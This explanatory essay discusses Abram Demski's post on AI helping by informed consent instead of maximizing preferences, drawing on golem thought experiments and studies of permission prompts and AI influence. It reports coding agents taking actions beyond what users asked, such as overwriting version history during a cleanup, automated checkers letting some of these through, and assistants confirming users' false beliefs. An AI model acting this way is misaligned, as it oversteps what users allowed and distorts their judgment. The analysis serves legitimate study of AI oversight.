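# Abram Demski's "Non-Consequentialist Cooperation?": helping people by consent instead of maximizing their preferences

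## Two ideas of helping, and the golem thought experiments

"Non-Consequentialist Cooperation?" is a short essay by Abram Demski, a researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want. He posted it on 11 January 2019 to LessWrong, a discussion site for reasoning and AI, and to its more technical sister site, the Alignment Forum. Demski asks what it means to help someone, and whether a machine could help people by acting only with their consent, instead of working out what they value and producing as much of it as possible. He called the essay "a very rough intuition pump", meaning a story that draws out a judgment, and offered no algorithm. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) listed it among new forum posts in its February 2019 newsletter.

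### Value learning and what Demski wanted instead

Demski contrasts his idea with value learning, in which an AI learns what people value from evidence such as their behaviour. In the ambitious form he describes, the AI figures out what humans value and then works to optimize that. It learns a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number. If U(o) is the number for outcome o, and P(o | a) is the probability that action a leads to o, the AI adds up P(o | a) × U(o) over all outcomes for each action and takes the action with the largest total.

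Permission has no special weight in that sum. Suppose the AI concludes that its owner would be happier in another city. If the owner's objections don't lower the total enough, the best action is to arrange the move. An ambitious value learner might find that people value being asked, and take that into account. Commenters on the post mainly disagreed about whether this is enough.

Demski says his alternative draws on libertarian or anarcho-capitalist ideas, though he also thought it was closer in some ways to what people do when they try to help each other. Most people who help a neighbour with a fence do the job the neighbour wants done, without a theory of what would be good for the neighbour overall. They don't interfere in the rest of the neighbour's life, even when they have opinions about it.

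The value at stake is autonomy, a person's freedom to make their own decisions, including bad ones. When a commenter asked for a clearer definition, Demski answered that respecting autonomy means leaving people's freedom intact, not making decisions for them without prior permission, and not working from assumptions about what is good or bad for them.

### Promoting a value and respecting it

The post's title refers to consequentialism. Nye, Plunkett and Ku (2015), in *Non-Consequentialism Demystified*, use the word for theories on which an act's moral status depends only on how good its outcomes are. They distinguish this direct kind from indirect versions, on which an act's moral status depends on the outcomes of something else, such as everyone accepting a certain set of rules.

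Utilitarianism is the best-known kind of consequentialism, and utilitarians disagree about what makes an outcome good. Hedonic utilitarians value pleasure and the absence of suffering, while preference utilitarians value individuals getting what they want for themselves, whether or not this makes them feel better.

A consequentialist can also care about autonomy, by treating it as one of the good things an outcome may contain. Such a person promotes autonomy, and will approve of destroying a little of it to save a lot. If deceiving one person today would stop someone else from deceiving five people tomorrow, the promoter has a reason to deceive. Someone who respects autonomy as a constraint won't do it, because a constraint limits what an agent may do, and a better outcome does not by itself override it. The two views can also conflict when only one person's autonomy is at stake. A promoter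 might overrule you this year so that you have more choices over the next twenty.

### The Suffering Golem

Demski came to the idea through a conversation with a friend, Andrew Forrester, about a puzzle. Demski didn't know who had invented it. A golem, an artificial creature from Jewish folklore, suffers terribly at every moment but says it wants to go on living. Do you kill it?

The puzzle is meant to sort people by what drives their altruism. If killing the golem seems good to you, you are a hedonic utilitarian, because you give its wish to live no weight against the pain. If you would leave it alive, you are more likely a preference utilitarian. Demski leans toward the second view but doesn't think the answer is obvious.

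Forrester would not kill the golem either. His reason, as Demski recalls it, was roughly "it's none of your business", though he added that you could provide convenient means of suicide if you wanted to. Someone who offers the golem a way out cares how it fares but still leaves the decision to the golem, so Demski did not take this answer as indifference. A preference utilitarian would also spare the golem, but because it wants to live, which makes its living the better outcome. The case doesn't distinguish the two views, because what the golem wants and what it decides are the same.

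### The Confused Golem

So Demski changed the story. The second golem is as miserable as the first and really wants to die, but it can't face this and believes that it loves life. With enough thought it might discover what it really prefers, but not for a long time. Do you kill this one?

| | Suffering Golem | Confused Golem |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonic utilitarian | Kill it, to end the suffering | Kill it, for the same reason |
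| Preference utilitarian | Leave it alive, because it wants to live | Kill it, because it would really prefer to die |
| Someone who respects autonomy | Leave it alive, because the decision is the golem's | Leave it alive, because the decision is still the golem's |

The last two rows differ only in the right-hand column, where the golem's decision conflicts with its preference. The preference utilitarian's verdict there is an inference, since Demski doesn't state it, and it depends on which preferences count. A preference utilitarian who went by what people believe they want would spare the Confused Golem too. But many preference utilitarians go by what a person would want if they were thinking clearly and knew the facts. They have a good reason to, since people are often wrong about what will satisfy them. An ambitious value learner that infers preferences from behaviour could likewise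 learn the golem's real preference long before the golem does, and would then have a reason to act on it.

One commenter thought that preference utilitarianism "really falls apart" once you can't trust expressed preferences to be true and durable. Someone replied, conceding only that it becomes much harder to put into practice. The golem story supports the reply on this point, since its helper knows the hidden preference perfectly and so doesn't face the practical difficulty. The story still leaves open whether that knowledge entitles the helper to act.

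Demski also limits how you may talk to the golem. You might discuss what it wants, but you wouldn't "actively optimize for convincing it" that it wants to die, because that would subtract from its autonomy. This is stricter than a ban on lying. In the story, the golem really would prefer to die, so a persuader could use only true statements and still break the rule by choosing each one to convince the golem. In an ordinary conversation, the golem might also reach a conclusion the helper didn't expect. It is hard to say where discussion stops and optimizing starts, and Demski doesn't draw a line. Forrester's other suggestion wouldn't help much here either, because a golem that believes it loves life won't use the means of suicide.

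### Real sufferers, and how much a helper can know

A commenter on the post objected that the Suffering Golem is not a thought experiment, because there are real people in great and untreatable pain, some of whom wish to die and some of whom do not. The commenter asked whether anyone should kill a person of sound mind who has clearly said they do not wish to die, and whether the law should excuse the killing because it prevents suffering, and answered no.

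Another commenter replied that human cases bring in confounding factors, above all the moral value people attach to human life. Someone may refuse to kill the patient for that reason without having any particular view about preferences or autonomy. A golem's life has no settled value, so the answer depends more on the moral framework in use. The commenter also thought it misleading to ask what one should do, because the story is meant to show which framework an action belongs to. This is a fair defence of using the puzzle to sort actions by framework, but it doesn't answer the first commenter's point for anyone who wants to apply the golem's lesson to a machine that will live among people.

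A third commenter was strongly against killing a sufferer under heavy uncertainty, but thought it "probably right" if you could read the sufferer's source code or measure their experience, and so knew for certain that the rest of their life had negative value to them. The same commenter doubted that anyone in constant deep pain is of sound mind on the subject. Where Forrester would supply the means for suicide, this commenter would put barriers in the way, so that a person would have to sustain the wish and work for it.

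This distinction affects how to read the table. Many people would hesitate to kill the Confused Golem, but some would hesitate because nobody in real life has the knowledge they are given in the story. If their reluctance disappears once they accept that they have that knowledge, it was caution, and a preference utilitarian can be cautious too. Only someone who still says no, knowing exactly what the golem would prefer, is treating its autonomy as a constraint. Demski thought Forrester would probably say no, but he doesn't report having asked him.

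### Is a self-deceived choice autonomous?

One might object that the Confused Golem has no autonomy to respect, because its decision to live rests on a mistake about itself. We can test this objection with a distinction from the philosopher David Enoch's *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (2020). Enoch holds that consent matters because autonomy does, and he distinguishes two values that are both called autonomy: sovereignty, which is having the final say on a matter, and nonalienation, which is having your own values or deep commitments settle it. The two usually go together, but a paternalist who makes a weak-willed person live up to their own principles may serve nonalienation while violating sovereignty.

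Killing the golem plainly overrides its sovereignty. It is harder to say whether it also violates nonalienation, and the nearest case is Enoch's discussion of the fox and the grapes. The fox can't reach the grapes and persuades himself that they are sour. Enoch finds this irrational in one respect, since being out of reach is no evidence of sourness, but he does not conclude that the fox's new preference lacks autonomy. In the cases that concern him most, injustice is what undermines autonomy. A preference is less the agent's own if it formed under conditions that violated the agent's rights. His central example is a woman in a patriarchal community who starves herself so that her husband can eat more than he needs. She may endorse the choice completely, but that doesn't make her the author of her life. The fox would be in her position if someone had wrongfully taken grapes that were his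 and he had then stopped wanting them.

Demski doesn't say how his golem came to be confused, which matters under Enoch's test. If it talked itself into loving life because the truth was unbearable, it resembles the fox, and self-deception alone doesn't disqualify its choice. If its maker tricked it into loving life to keep it working, the choice is much less its own, although the golem's state of mind might be the same in both cases. Enoch also allows that false beliefs, and sometimes plain ignorance, can weaken the force of consent, and the golem is wrong about something as basic as whether it wants to exist.

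Even then it doesn't follow that anyone may kill it. In Enoch's account, a lack of autonomy is never in itself a reason to interfere. It removes one reason against interfering, which makes it easier for other reasons to justify interference. The golem hates every moment of its life, which is a powerful reason to interfere and so a problem for Demski's verdict. Enoch also takes very seriously the practical difficulty of knowing another's mind, but the story removes that difficulty, leaving sovereignty to protect the golem. Enoch suspects that there may be "something superficial" about sovereignty, but insists that it can be extremely important. To justify sparing the Confused Golem, it must be important enough to outweigh a lifetime of misery.

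### When helping becomes imposing

In an essay on altruism, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers the same problem from the helper's side, asking what happens when a helper's idea of a person's good differs from what that person wants. He imagines someone who wants to help him and can either send him on a luxury cruise or raise by 5% the chance that humanity one day creates a utopia he will never see. He would much prefer the second, and he would be furious if the helper bought the cruise for his sake. In another case, Sally and Bob both mostly want pleasure for Sally. A helper who counts only pleasure gives them five units each, though both would have preferred nine for Sally and none for Bob.

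Carlsmith says that such helpers are, to a degree, imposing their will. This criticism applies most strongly to those who believe that no fact independent of anyone's attitudes determines what is good for a person, since they can't appeal to any authority higher than their own opinion. A hedonic utilitarian who kills the Suffering Golem is open to an extreme form of the criticism.

Carlsmith is drawn to the obvious solution, which is to give people whatever they would want after ideal reflection, but he rejects it as a complete account of altruism. If enough distant creatures had a passion for paperclips, the helper would have to build paperclip factories instead of saving lives, and the preferences of enough sadists could outweigh those of their victim. He accepts that altruism involves some imposing, within limits, and he thinks a helper should lean hard toward helping others on their own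 terms.

The Confused Golem adds a difficulty that his examples mostly lack. Sally and Bob know what they want, and would still want it after reflecting. The golem doesn't yet know what it would want after reflecting, so a helper who fulfils that wish overrules the present golem, the only one the helper can consult. Carlsmith mentions a more modest standard, that those who receive help should at least be glad of it. A patient whose family pushed them into treatment may be glad of it a year later. The golem could never be glad of being killed, because its death would end the reflection that might have led it to agree. If the helper holds back, the golem may go on hating its life for as long as its confusion lasts, which in Demski's story is a very long time.

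## How a robot that acts only on informed consent would work

Demski illustrates helping by consent with a hypothetical household robot. It would do nothing until it was confident that you wanted it to act and that you understood the consequences.

### From the box to the first command

Once you buy the robot and put it in your house, it can sit there without breaking its rule, because you put it there and the consequences of its presence result from your own choice. But the robot also has to watch you to get evidence about what you consent to, and Demski admits that this may violate informed consent. He answers that the packaging carries prominent warnings, so the robot starts with a high probability that you know about the watching and accept it. If it later infers that you don't understand this, it may shut itself off.

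The robot then waits until it is confident that you have read the whole instruction booklet, which contains the basic facts about how it functions. After that you may give it commands, but the booklet recommends first saying, "I consent to discuss the meaning of my commands with you, the robot." This allows the robot to ask what you meant by a command and to tell you about likely consequences you seem to have missed. If you skip this step, the robot will often do nothing and not explain why, presumably because explaining also requires your consent.

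The other recommended command is "Let's discuss how we can work together." During that conversation, the robot may ask what you like, what you dislike, and what you struggle with, and may suggest ways to help, many of them invented on the spot. At some point it will probably ask whether it should always be this candid or only when you request it.

### What the robot may not ask

An ambitious value learner would have good reason to use that conversation to learn as much about you as it could. Demski's robot isn't allowed to pry into your personal life with the questions that would reveal the most about your values and difficulties, even if asking them were the most useful thing it could do in the interview. Many people are uncomfortable discussing certain topics. When you offer to discuss working together, you don't expect an interrogation, so your consent to the conversation doesn't cover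 one.

The limit applies to the robot's inferences as well as its questions. You may accidentally reveal enough for it to work out a personal detail you don't want it to know, so it has to be careful with such inferences too. Even asking whether a topic is acceptable may be unwelcome, and in that case the robot has to avoid the topic unless you bring it up. Suppose an owner drinks too much and the robot sees the empty bottles. A value learner would treat the bottles as evidence about what she needs, but Demski's robot might have to avoid the subject for years, which is a real drawback if she would have welcomed help.

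Demski is less sure whether the robot may gently steer users toward being more open. That isn't an obvious consequence of discussing possible tasks, but it may be normal enough in a conversation to be fine. The booklet could also warn users about it, so that they expect it and consent to it. This gives a lot of power to whoever writes the booklet, since a manufacturer could add a warning about almost anything, including prying, and then treat it as agreed. Users' only protection is the requirement that they really understand what they have read.

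### Explicit and inferred consent

Demski thinks that requiring explicit consent, meaning permission stated in words for each particular action, is "so impractical as to border on meaninglessness". You would have to approve every motor command, down to each movement of the robot's arm. Any looser version, in which "make me a coffee" also covers the reaching and pouring, already relies on inferred consent. Similarly, if the robot knows that you like cream in your coffee, it can reasonably add the cream without asking every time.

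He also objects that the requirement treats dictionary-definition English as too special, since people convey what they mean in many other ways, sometimes with just a glance. Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz (2019), in *When Exceptions Are the Norm*, reach a similar view through the law of torts, which covers private wrongs such as battery and trespass. They treat consent as a state of mind, for which words and gestures are only evidence. A diner who tells the waiter "You may take my plate" consents expressly, while one who holds out her glass for water leaves the waiter to infer it. In another example, a restaurant host steps close to a guest and says "May I?", and the guest extends his arms. The guest has agreed to let the host take his coat but not to a pat-down, although the same gesture might well mean that at an airport.

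The owner can also say yes without consenting. If someone forces her to say it, the robot has explicit consent but shouldn't infer that she consents.

Sarathy and colleagues describe another kind, apparent consent, in which a person doesn't consent but the other party reasonably believes they do. For example, a nurse taking a patient's blood pressure may touch the patient without knowing about their aversion to touch. Apparent consent may excuse the nurse, but Sarathy and colleagues still consider the act morally wrong. Demski's robot acts on its confidence that you consent, so when that confidence is reasonable but mistaken, the robot has only apparent consent.

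Demski accepts that explicit consent carries a much lower risk of misunderstanding, which is why people often insist on it when the stakes are high. He suggests two other ways to reduce the risk. The robot could require more confidence for more important matters, so that in practice it would need explicit consent for anything important. Its designers could also use highly robust machine learning, so that the robot would be very unlikely to be confident for bad reasons. He notes that measuring importance creates safety concerns too. For example, a robot that wrongly classed the sale of a house as trivial would require the least confidence before going ahead.

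### The definition and a worked example

When a commenter asked how anyone could detect an infringement of autonomy, Demski replied that he would define informed consent and work from that, rather than measure autonomy directly and optimize for it. By his definition, you have given informed consent to X when you want the AI to do X and understand the consequences. X is something like a probability distribution over plans, meaning a range of plans the AI might carry out, with a probability for each. An owner who asks for coffee agrees to a range of likely ways of making it, rather than to one exact series of movements. Demski called this formalization very rough.

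Here is an illustration, with invented numbers. The robot thinks it 98% likely that its owner wants X, and 99% likely that she understands the consequences if she does want it. The probability that both are true is

0.98 × 0.99 ≈ 0.97.

If X is putting cream in her coffee and the robot's threshold for such things is 0.9, it adds the cream. If X is selling her car and the threshold is 0.999, it asks her first, provided she has given it permission to discuss her commands; otherwise it does nothing.

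The result can never be higher than the smaller of the two numbers, so the robot needs more than a firm "yes" before it sells the car. A firm "yes" might raise the first number to almost 1, but the result would still be only about 0.99. The robot also has to make sure the owner knows what will follow, for instance that she won't be able to get the car back.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, tested how well a machine can predict this kind of permission. They asked about 200 people in the United States whether an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, could share particular pieces of their data with tools such as a travel-booking service. Their predictor, which combined each person's earlier answers with those of similar people, was right 85.1% of the time. Among predictions made with a confidence of at least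 0.91, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but those predictions covered only 25.9% of the requests. A robot that acted only on those predictions would have to ask its owner about the other three quarters. For one participant, whose answers varied widely between areas of life, the predictor was right only 49% of the time.

The predictor used o3-mini, an OpenAI model that newer ones have far surpassed, so these numbers could probably be higher today. But the predictor learned what people would decide, whether or not they understood the decision. When participants wrongly believed that a tool needed some piece of data, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time, and even a perfect predictor of their decisions would repeat that mistake.

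Inferred consent is also in commercial use. Claude Code, an agent from the AI company Anthropic that writes and runs software, has an "auto mode" in which a second AI model checks the agent's riskier actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a test on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. The checking model let 17% of them through. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, it had correctly flagged the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as something the user had consented to. For example, a user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the model treated this as permission to overwrite the version history. In Demski's terms, the agent chose a plan outside the range of ordinary cleanups the user had agreed to.

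### Which consequences the owner must understand

Nobody understands all the consequences of any action. If the robot walks to the grocery store to buy bananas, the tiny disturbances it makes in the air will eventually change which hurricanes destroy which cities. Demski thinks you can give informed consent to the errand without knowing this. But if the robot walks in just the right way to set off a series of severe hurricanes, and these cause an economic collapse that would not otherwise have happened, you would have to consent to that separately, because it is a significant and unexpected consequence of buying bananas.

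His rough definition suggests a way to tell the two trips apart, although he doesn't make this connection. You consent to a range of ordinary walks to the store. Each will affect the weather in ways nobody can predict, so the overall danger from storms stays about the same. A robot that picks out the one walk that leads to collapse is no longer choosing from that range, even if its walk looks like any other.

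Demski compares the difficulty to that of designing an impact measure, a number for how much an action changes the world. Researchers hope to use such measures to penalize large side effects. An impact measure shouldn't penalize an AI for ordinary butterfly effects either, but it should penalize an action that foreseeably makes the pattern of hurricanes worse for things that matter. Both ideas need an account of which changes count, but they use it differently because consent depends on what the owner expects. She may ask the robot to demolish her garage, which has a large impact, without agreeing to let it read her diary while dusting, which may have a tiny one.

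The robot may also be a mild optimizer, which pursues a goal without searching for the most extreme way to achieve it. Demski gives two reasons: the robot must avoid thinking about things unless that thinking is an understood consequence of its commands, and human expectations somehow limit which plans it may use. He says he isn't sure how the second limit would work. A drawback of that limit is that some unexpected plans are good, so a robot that thought of a much better way to run your household would have to describe it to you and wait for your consent.

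Informed consent requires transparency, since you can't approve an effect that the robot can't describe in terms you understand. The robot would also need your consent to resist shutdown, so Demski thought it might be corrigible, or disposed to accept correction.

### Consent that nobody reads

One commenter liked the framework but was reminded of website notices that treat continued browsing as consent to cookies, and of other user agreements that nobody reads. Taken literally, Demski's definition excludes such cases, because a click without understanding isn't informed consent and his robot waits until it is confident that you have read the booklet. The objection is more serious in practice. If owners rarely read booklets, the robot will either sit idle in most homes or have to accept weaker evidence of understanding, and a company that wants to sell robots will prefer the weaker evidence.

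Even an owner who reads the packaging may not be giving informed consent. In *Knowledge Isn't Power*, a theoretical paper on law and ethics, Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) argue that informed consent requires people to understand and absorb information, as well as receive it. A patient who agrees to a "tissue removal" may not realize that the surgeon will take out an entire organ. Social robots, which use faces, voices and gestures to interact with people, make understanding harder because their appearance can mislead people about what they do. A robot that closes its eyes seems to have stopped watching, but it may have cameras elsewhere. Demski's robot has to watch its owner constantly, and if it were lifelike, it could give her the opposite impression every day, even if she had read on the packaging that it watches her.

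Berzuk and colleagues also doubt that an informed person always chooses freely. They cite an experiment in which people knew they could quit a dull task at any time, yet almost half obeyed a robot that pressed them to continue. They advise designers to reduce the mismatch between what a robot seems to do and what it does, but accept that some mismatch is necessary in all social robots.

The commenter's worry is easier to measure with coding agents, which may ask their users for permission dozens of times a day. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), up from an earlier figure of 93%. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so a high rate isn't alarming in itself. But Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous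 command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing permission requests with automated checks, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

This result is a problem for Demski's first safeguard, which relies on explicit consent to produce high confidence. The testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands, so even if they approved every safe one, an approval would be only 1.16 times as likely for a safe command as for a dangerous one (1 / 0.864). Suppose the robot is 90% sure, before asking, that its owner would want an action if she understood it. If she approves requests as readily as these testers did, her approval should raise that to only about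 91%.

People who use such agents for a living report similar habits. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 107 software practitioners answered survey questions on permissions: 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skim them, and 20.6% approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to help much. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), 64% of the 203 developers surveyed often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 70% among those who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents and 43% among those who hadn't. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more carelessly.

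These findings support Demski's view that a robot shouldn't need explicit consent for everything, because people seem to give less attention to each request when they get many, which makes their answers less informative. A robot that never asks about cream is more likely to get a considered answer about the car. People still examine some requests more closely. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, although some of those rejections may reflect a preference for another approach.

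A robot can also ask less often if its owner agrees on rules with it in advance, much as the owner in Demski's example does when she discusses how to work together. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared such rules with approval of each action and with automated review. Salerno and colleagues report that the rules blocked less overreach than either alternative. Participants had set most of the rules to "ask", so they still had to decide later, and they explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

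As a remedy, the commenter who brought up cookie notices proposed that the robot rephrase the command. If Alice asks for coffee in bed and the robot asks whether to pour the coffee in the bed, she will notice the misunderstanding in time. Permission requests for coding agents often don't give users that chance, because they show a command instead of its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script, which looks routine but authorizes whatever code the script contains.

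Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whether people decide better when they can see the consequences. In one of their scenarios, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent later asks to send the auditor a file it built from the raw invoices. The request looks harmless unless you know where the file came from. Eighty volunteers judged requests like this, each using one of four interfaces. Three of the interfaces compare as follows.

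| What participants saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A conventional request | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| The user's instructions and a full log of events | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Hossain and colleagues couldn't rule out that stating the consequence made no further difference to unsafe approvals. Even with the best interface, participants took about twice as long as with a conventional request and still approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. If the probability of understanding in the worked example is 0.82 instead of 0.99, the result falls from 0.97 to about 0.80, which is below even the threshold for cream. The tasks in the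 experiment were harder to follow than adding cream to coffee, but so are many of the jobs people would want a robot to help with.

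## Where consent is hard to infer or impossible to get

A clear request helps the owner decide, but the robot still has to interpret her decision. Demski expected his idea to face "essentially all the same conceptual difficulties as value learning, if not more". The robot has to know what a person believes before it can tell whether she is informed, and what she wants before it can tell whether she consents. It has to infer both from the behaviour of someone who isn't perfectly rational.

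### Many explanations for the same behaviour

Suppose an owner tells her robot to take out the recycling, and the box contains her late mother's letters. She may know they are there and want to be rid of them. She may treasure them and believe they are safe in a drawer. Or she may be knowingly throwing them out in anger and regret it by evening. She behaves the same way in all three cases, but she has clearly given informed consent only in the first, where she knows about the letters and really wants them gone.

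The robot can ask whether she knows about the letters, and usually that will settle it. But her answer is also behaviour, and to interpret it the robot has to assume that she says what she believes and can report what she wants. The second assumption would be false for the Confused Golem.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that observation alone can't remove the ambiguity. They describe a person by a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and contains all of the person's biases and mistakes. If π is the person's behaviour, then

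π = p(R).

For any behaviour π and any R, some planner produces π from R. One such planner produces π whatever R is. This holds even if the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

A perfect maximizer of a goal behaves exactly like a perfect minimizer of its opposite. If recycling the letters scores 1 and keeping them scores 0, someone who always takes the highest-scoring action recycles them. Someone who always takes the lowest-scoring action would also recycle them if recycling scored −1 and keeping them scored 0, although by those scores she would be better off keeping them.

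Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the robot can't rule out the second explanation by preferring simpler ones. Reversing both the goal and the planner barely lengthens the description, and some absurd explanations are simpler than the true one, because a realistic account of human biases is long. They conclude that the robot needs assumptions about people that it can't learn by watching them. Humans must already share some of these assumptions, since we often agree about when someone is being irrational.

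Demski's robot needs these assumptions as much as a value learner does, and may depend on them more. A value learner needs to know your beliefs mainly to work out what you want, while informed consent, as Demski defines it, itself requires your understanding. The robot does nothing when it is unsure, which prevents some mistakes, but wrong assumptions could still make it confident in a wrong conclusion.

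Asking questions is still the best practical remedy, and AI assistants have only recently begun to do it regularly. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 language models on six behaviours that support people's control over their lives. For each behaviour, one language model wrote 500 simulated user requests, and another, OpenAI's o3, took points off each reply for particular faults. One set of requests left out crucial information that a good assistant would ask for. Models averaged 24.2% on these requests, and 12 of the older ones scored under 10%. Four of the newest models at the time, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, scored between 62% and 81%. Today's models are more than a year newer and may do better.

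### Consent that the helper has produced

Demski thought a consent rule would help against manipulation. An AI that maximizes preference satisfaction might find it easier to change people's preferences than to satisfy them. In the comments, he argued that such manipulation usually involves fooling people, which violates their autonomy. He was much less concerned about cases where people understand that their values will change and agree to it, although he still wanted to make sure the AI didn't pressure them into agreeing.

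But a helper can shape a decision without fooling anyone. *Consent across power differentials* describes a babysitter who knows from experience what a child will notice, feel and ask for in each setting. The babysitter has to put the child in some setting, so it is hard to see how the child could meaningfully choose what happens. According to the post, if you have enough power over someone, you can manipulate any sign that you are respecting their wishes, even by accident. Intelligence, speed and knowledge count as power, and the problem remains even if the helper acts purely out of love. The post offers no solution, but suggests that people need room to change their minds later and that the only real answer may be to reduce the inequality of power.

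Demski's robot could easily be in the babysitter's position. Suppose it has learned that its owner accepts most suggestions at breakfast and refuses most late at night. It has to ask at some time, and it can mostly predict her answer whenever it asks. It doesn't need to lie to get a yes. If she agrees at breakfast, she wants what it proposes and understands the consequences, so her consent meets Demski's definition.

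Demski could reply that steering her is an action she hasn't agreed to. He took a similar view of convincing the golem that it wants to die. The robot would then have to distinguish steering from ordinary conversation.

Steven Byrnes, a researcher on AI safety and brain algorithms, argues that nobody has found a principled way to do this. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, he traces our idea of manipulation to intuitions about free will. If Bob lies to you about what a button does and you press it, we feel that Bob's will caused the press, not yours. This treats a person's will as having no causes of its own, but our desires have many causes, including conversations. The better an AI can predict how you will respond to what it tells you, the less sense it makes to ask whether the choice was really yours. We also tend to call influence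 "counsel" or "manipulation" depending on whether we like it.

Byrnes considers several ways to distinguish counsel from manipulation. Max Harms, another writer on alignment, had suggested as a stopgap that an AI should avoid changing what people want, compared with what they would want if it did nothing. Byrnes objects that even plain facts can change what people want. Another option is to count influence as counsel if it pushes a person toward what they would conclude with unlimited time to reflect, and as manipulation if it pushes them away. Byrnes thinks this test is worth considering but has no idea how to train an AI to be motivated by it. The test would also reverse Demski's verdict on the Confused Golem, because persuading the golem that it wants to die would count as counsel.

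An AI could also provide information without aiming at any particular decision, which is close to Demski's rule for talking to the golem. Byrnes likes much of this idea, but he doubts that an AI can explain something new and unintuitive without caring whether the listener understands it, and what people believe affects what they want. This is a problem for a robot that can't act until its owner understands the consequences. The objection isn't decisive, though, because the robot could try to help her correctly predict what will happen if she says yes, without having a preference about whether she does. It would still have to choose which of many true facts to mention.

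Byrnes also rejects Demski's later idea of "Vingean agency" as a solution. Something is a Vingean agent if you can predict its results more easily than the steps it will take to get them. If an AI brainwashed someone into loving paperclips, and that person then made an ingenious plan to produce more of them, they would still be a Vingean agent.

A commenter who defended the idea proposed asking whether the person who will undergo a change of mind considers it legitimate. The test comes from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's principle that if you learned you would later give a claim probability x, you should give it probability x now. You might well defer in this way to yourself after a week of research, but you wouldn't defer to yourself drunk. Similarly, many people avoid heroin although they know they would enjoy it and want more. The commenter admitted that what makes a change legitimate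 is still a big question, and Byrnes thought the word was helpful but not the precise definition he wanted.

Another commenter thought people could draw the line well enough using their own judgment. Byrnes worries that an AI could gradually shift that judgment too. He is concerned with AI far more capable than people, so the commenter may be right about less capable AI, such as a robot that mostly makes coffee.

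### Influence and approval in current assistants

In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon and colleagues test whether assistants leave people's values alone. The simulated user has an odd value, such as a strong attachment to palindromes, and must make a decision where that value conflicts with something conventional, such as money. A model loses points for steering the user toward the conventional option. In another test, the user asks the model to make an important life decision and promises to act on the answer. Models score higher if they leave the decision to the user.

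| Developer | Average score for leaving unusual values alone | Average score for leaving important decisions to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25.1% | 59.5% |
| Meta | 56.2% | 30.3% |
| xAI | 52.0% | 17.8% |
| All 25 models | 42.1% | 39.2% |

Models that go along with the user tend to do well in the first column and badly in the second. A low score in the second isn't clearly a failure by Demski's standard, because the user has asked for a decision and can consent to being given one. Human judges also often disagreed about which replies had which faults. When 468 people assessed a sample of replies, an individual's agreement with the average of the others was 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The o3 model's agreement with the human average was 0.58.

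Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI models to look for harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. They counted conversations that might distort a user's beliefs or lead the user to hand over moral judgments or personal decisions. About 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) carried a severe risk of distorted beliefs. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of at least one of the three effects.

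Signs of actual harm were rarer. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and in 0.018% they had taken actions that didn't fit their values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message written by the AI, then regretted it because the words didn't feel like their own. These rates are probably underestimates, since people who regret something may never tell the AI.

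Users usually suspected the falsehoods already and looked to the AI for confirmation, which it gave. The AI seldom invented them. This supports the claim that a helper can distort people's wishes by accident. Sharma and colleagues don't consider deference harmful in itself, but they see more potential for harm when it happens without informed consent.

The study also covered more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk, and also to those in which they had apparently adopted false beliefs. Approval was lower than average when users had acted against their values, often because they had noticed and regretted it. An AI that took a thumbs-up as evidence of informed consent would count some of its most harmful conversations as successes. We can't tell from the ratings whether users would have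 liked a better reply even more, and the study covers only one company's product, but the results show that approval can be poor evidence of whether someone has been misled.

### Animals, children and consequences nobody understands

Many people think it is fine to put down a suffering animal without its consent, or to take a protesting cat to the vet. Demski raises these cases himself and adds that one might say the same of children. He points out that a robot with absolute respect for human autonomy might be unable to change a baby's diaper.

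Demski suggests that other principles may apply where someone has no capacity for informed consent, but he also sees that adults lack this capacity for some consequences. If the robot can simply try to satisfy our preferences whenever nobody can understand what a plan will do, the exception will cover more plans as robots become more capable. The plans that change the world most may be the hardest to explain, and for those plans the robot would be an ordinary value learner. If the robot can't use this exception, it has to abandon any plan it can't explain, including some that would do a great deal of good.

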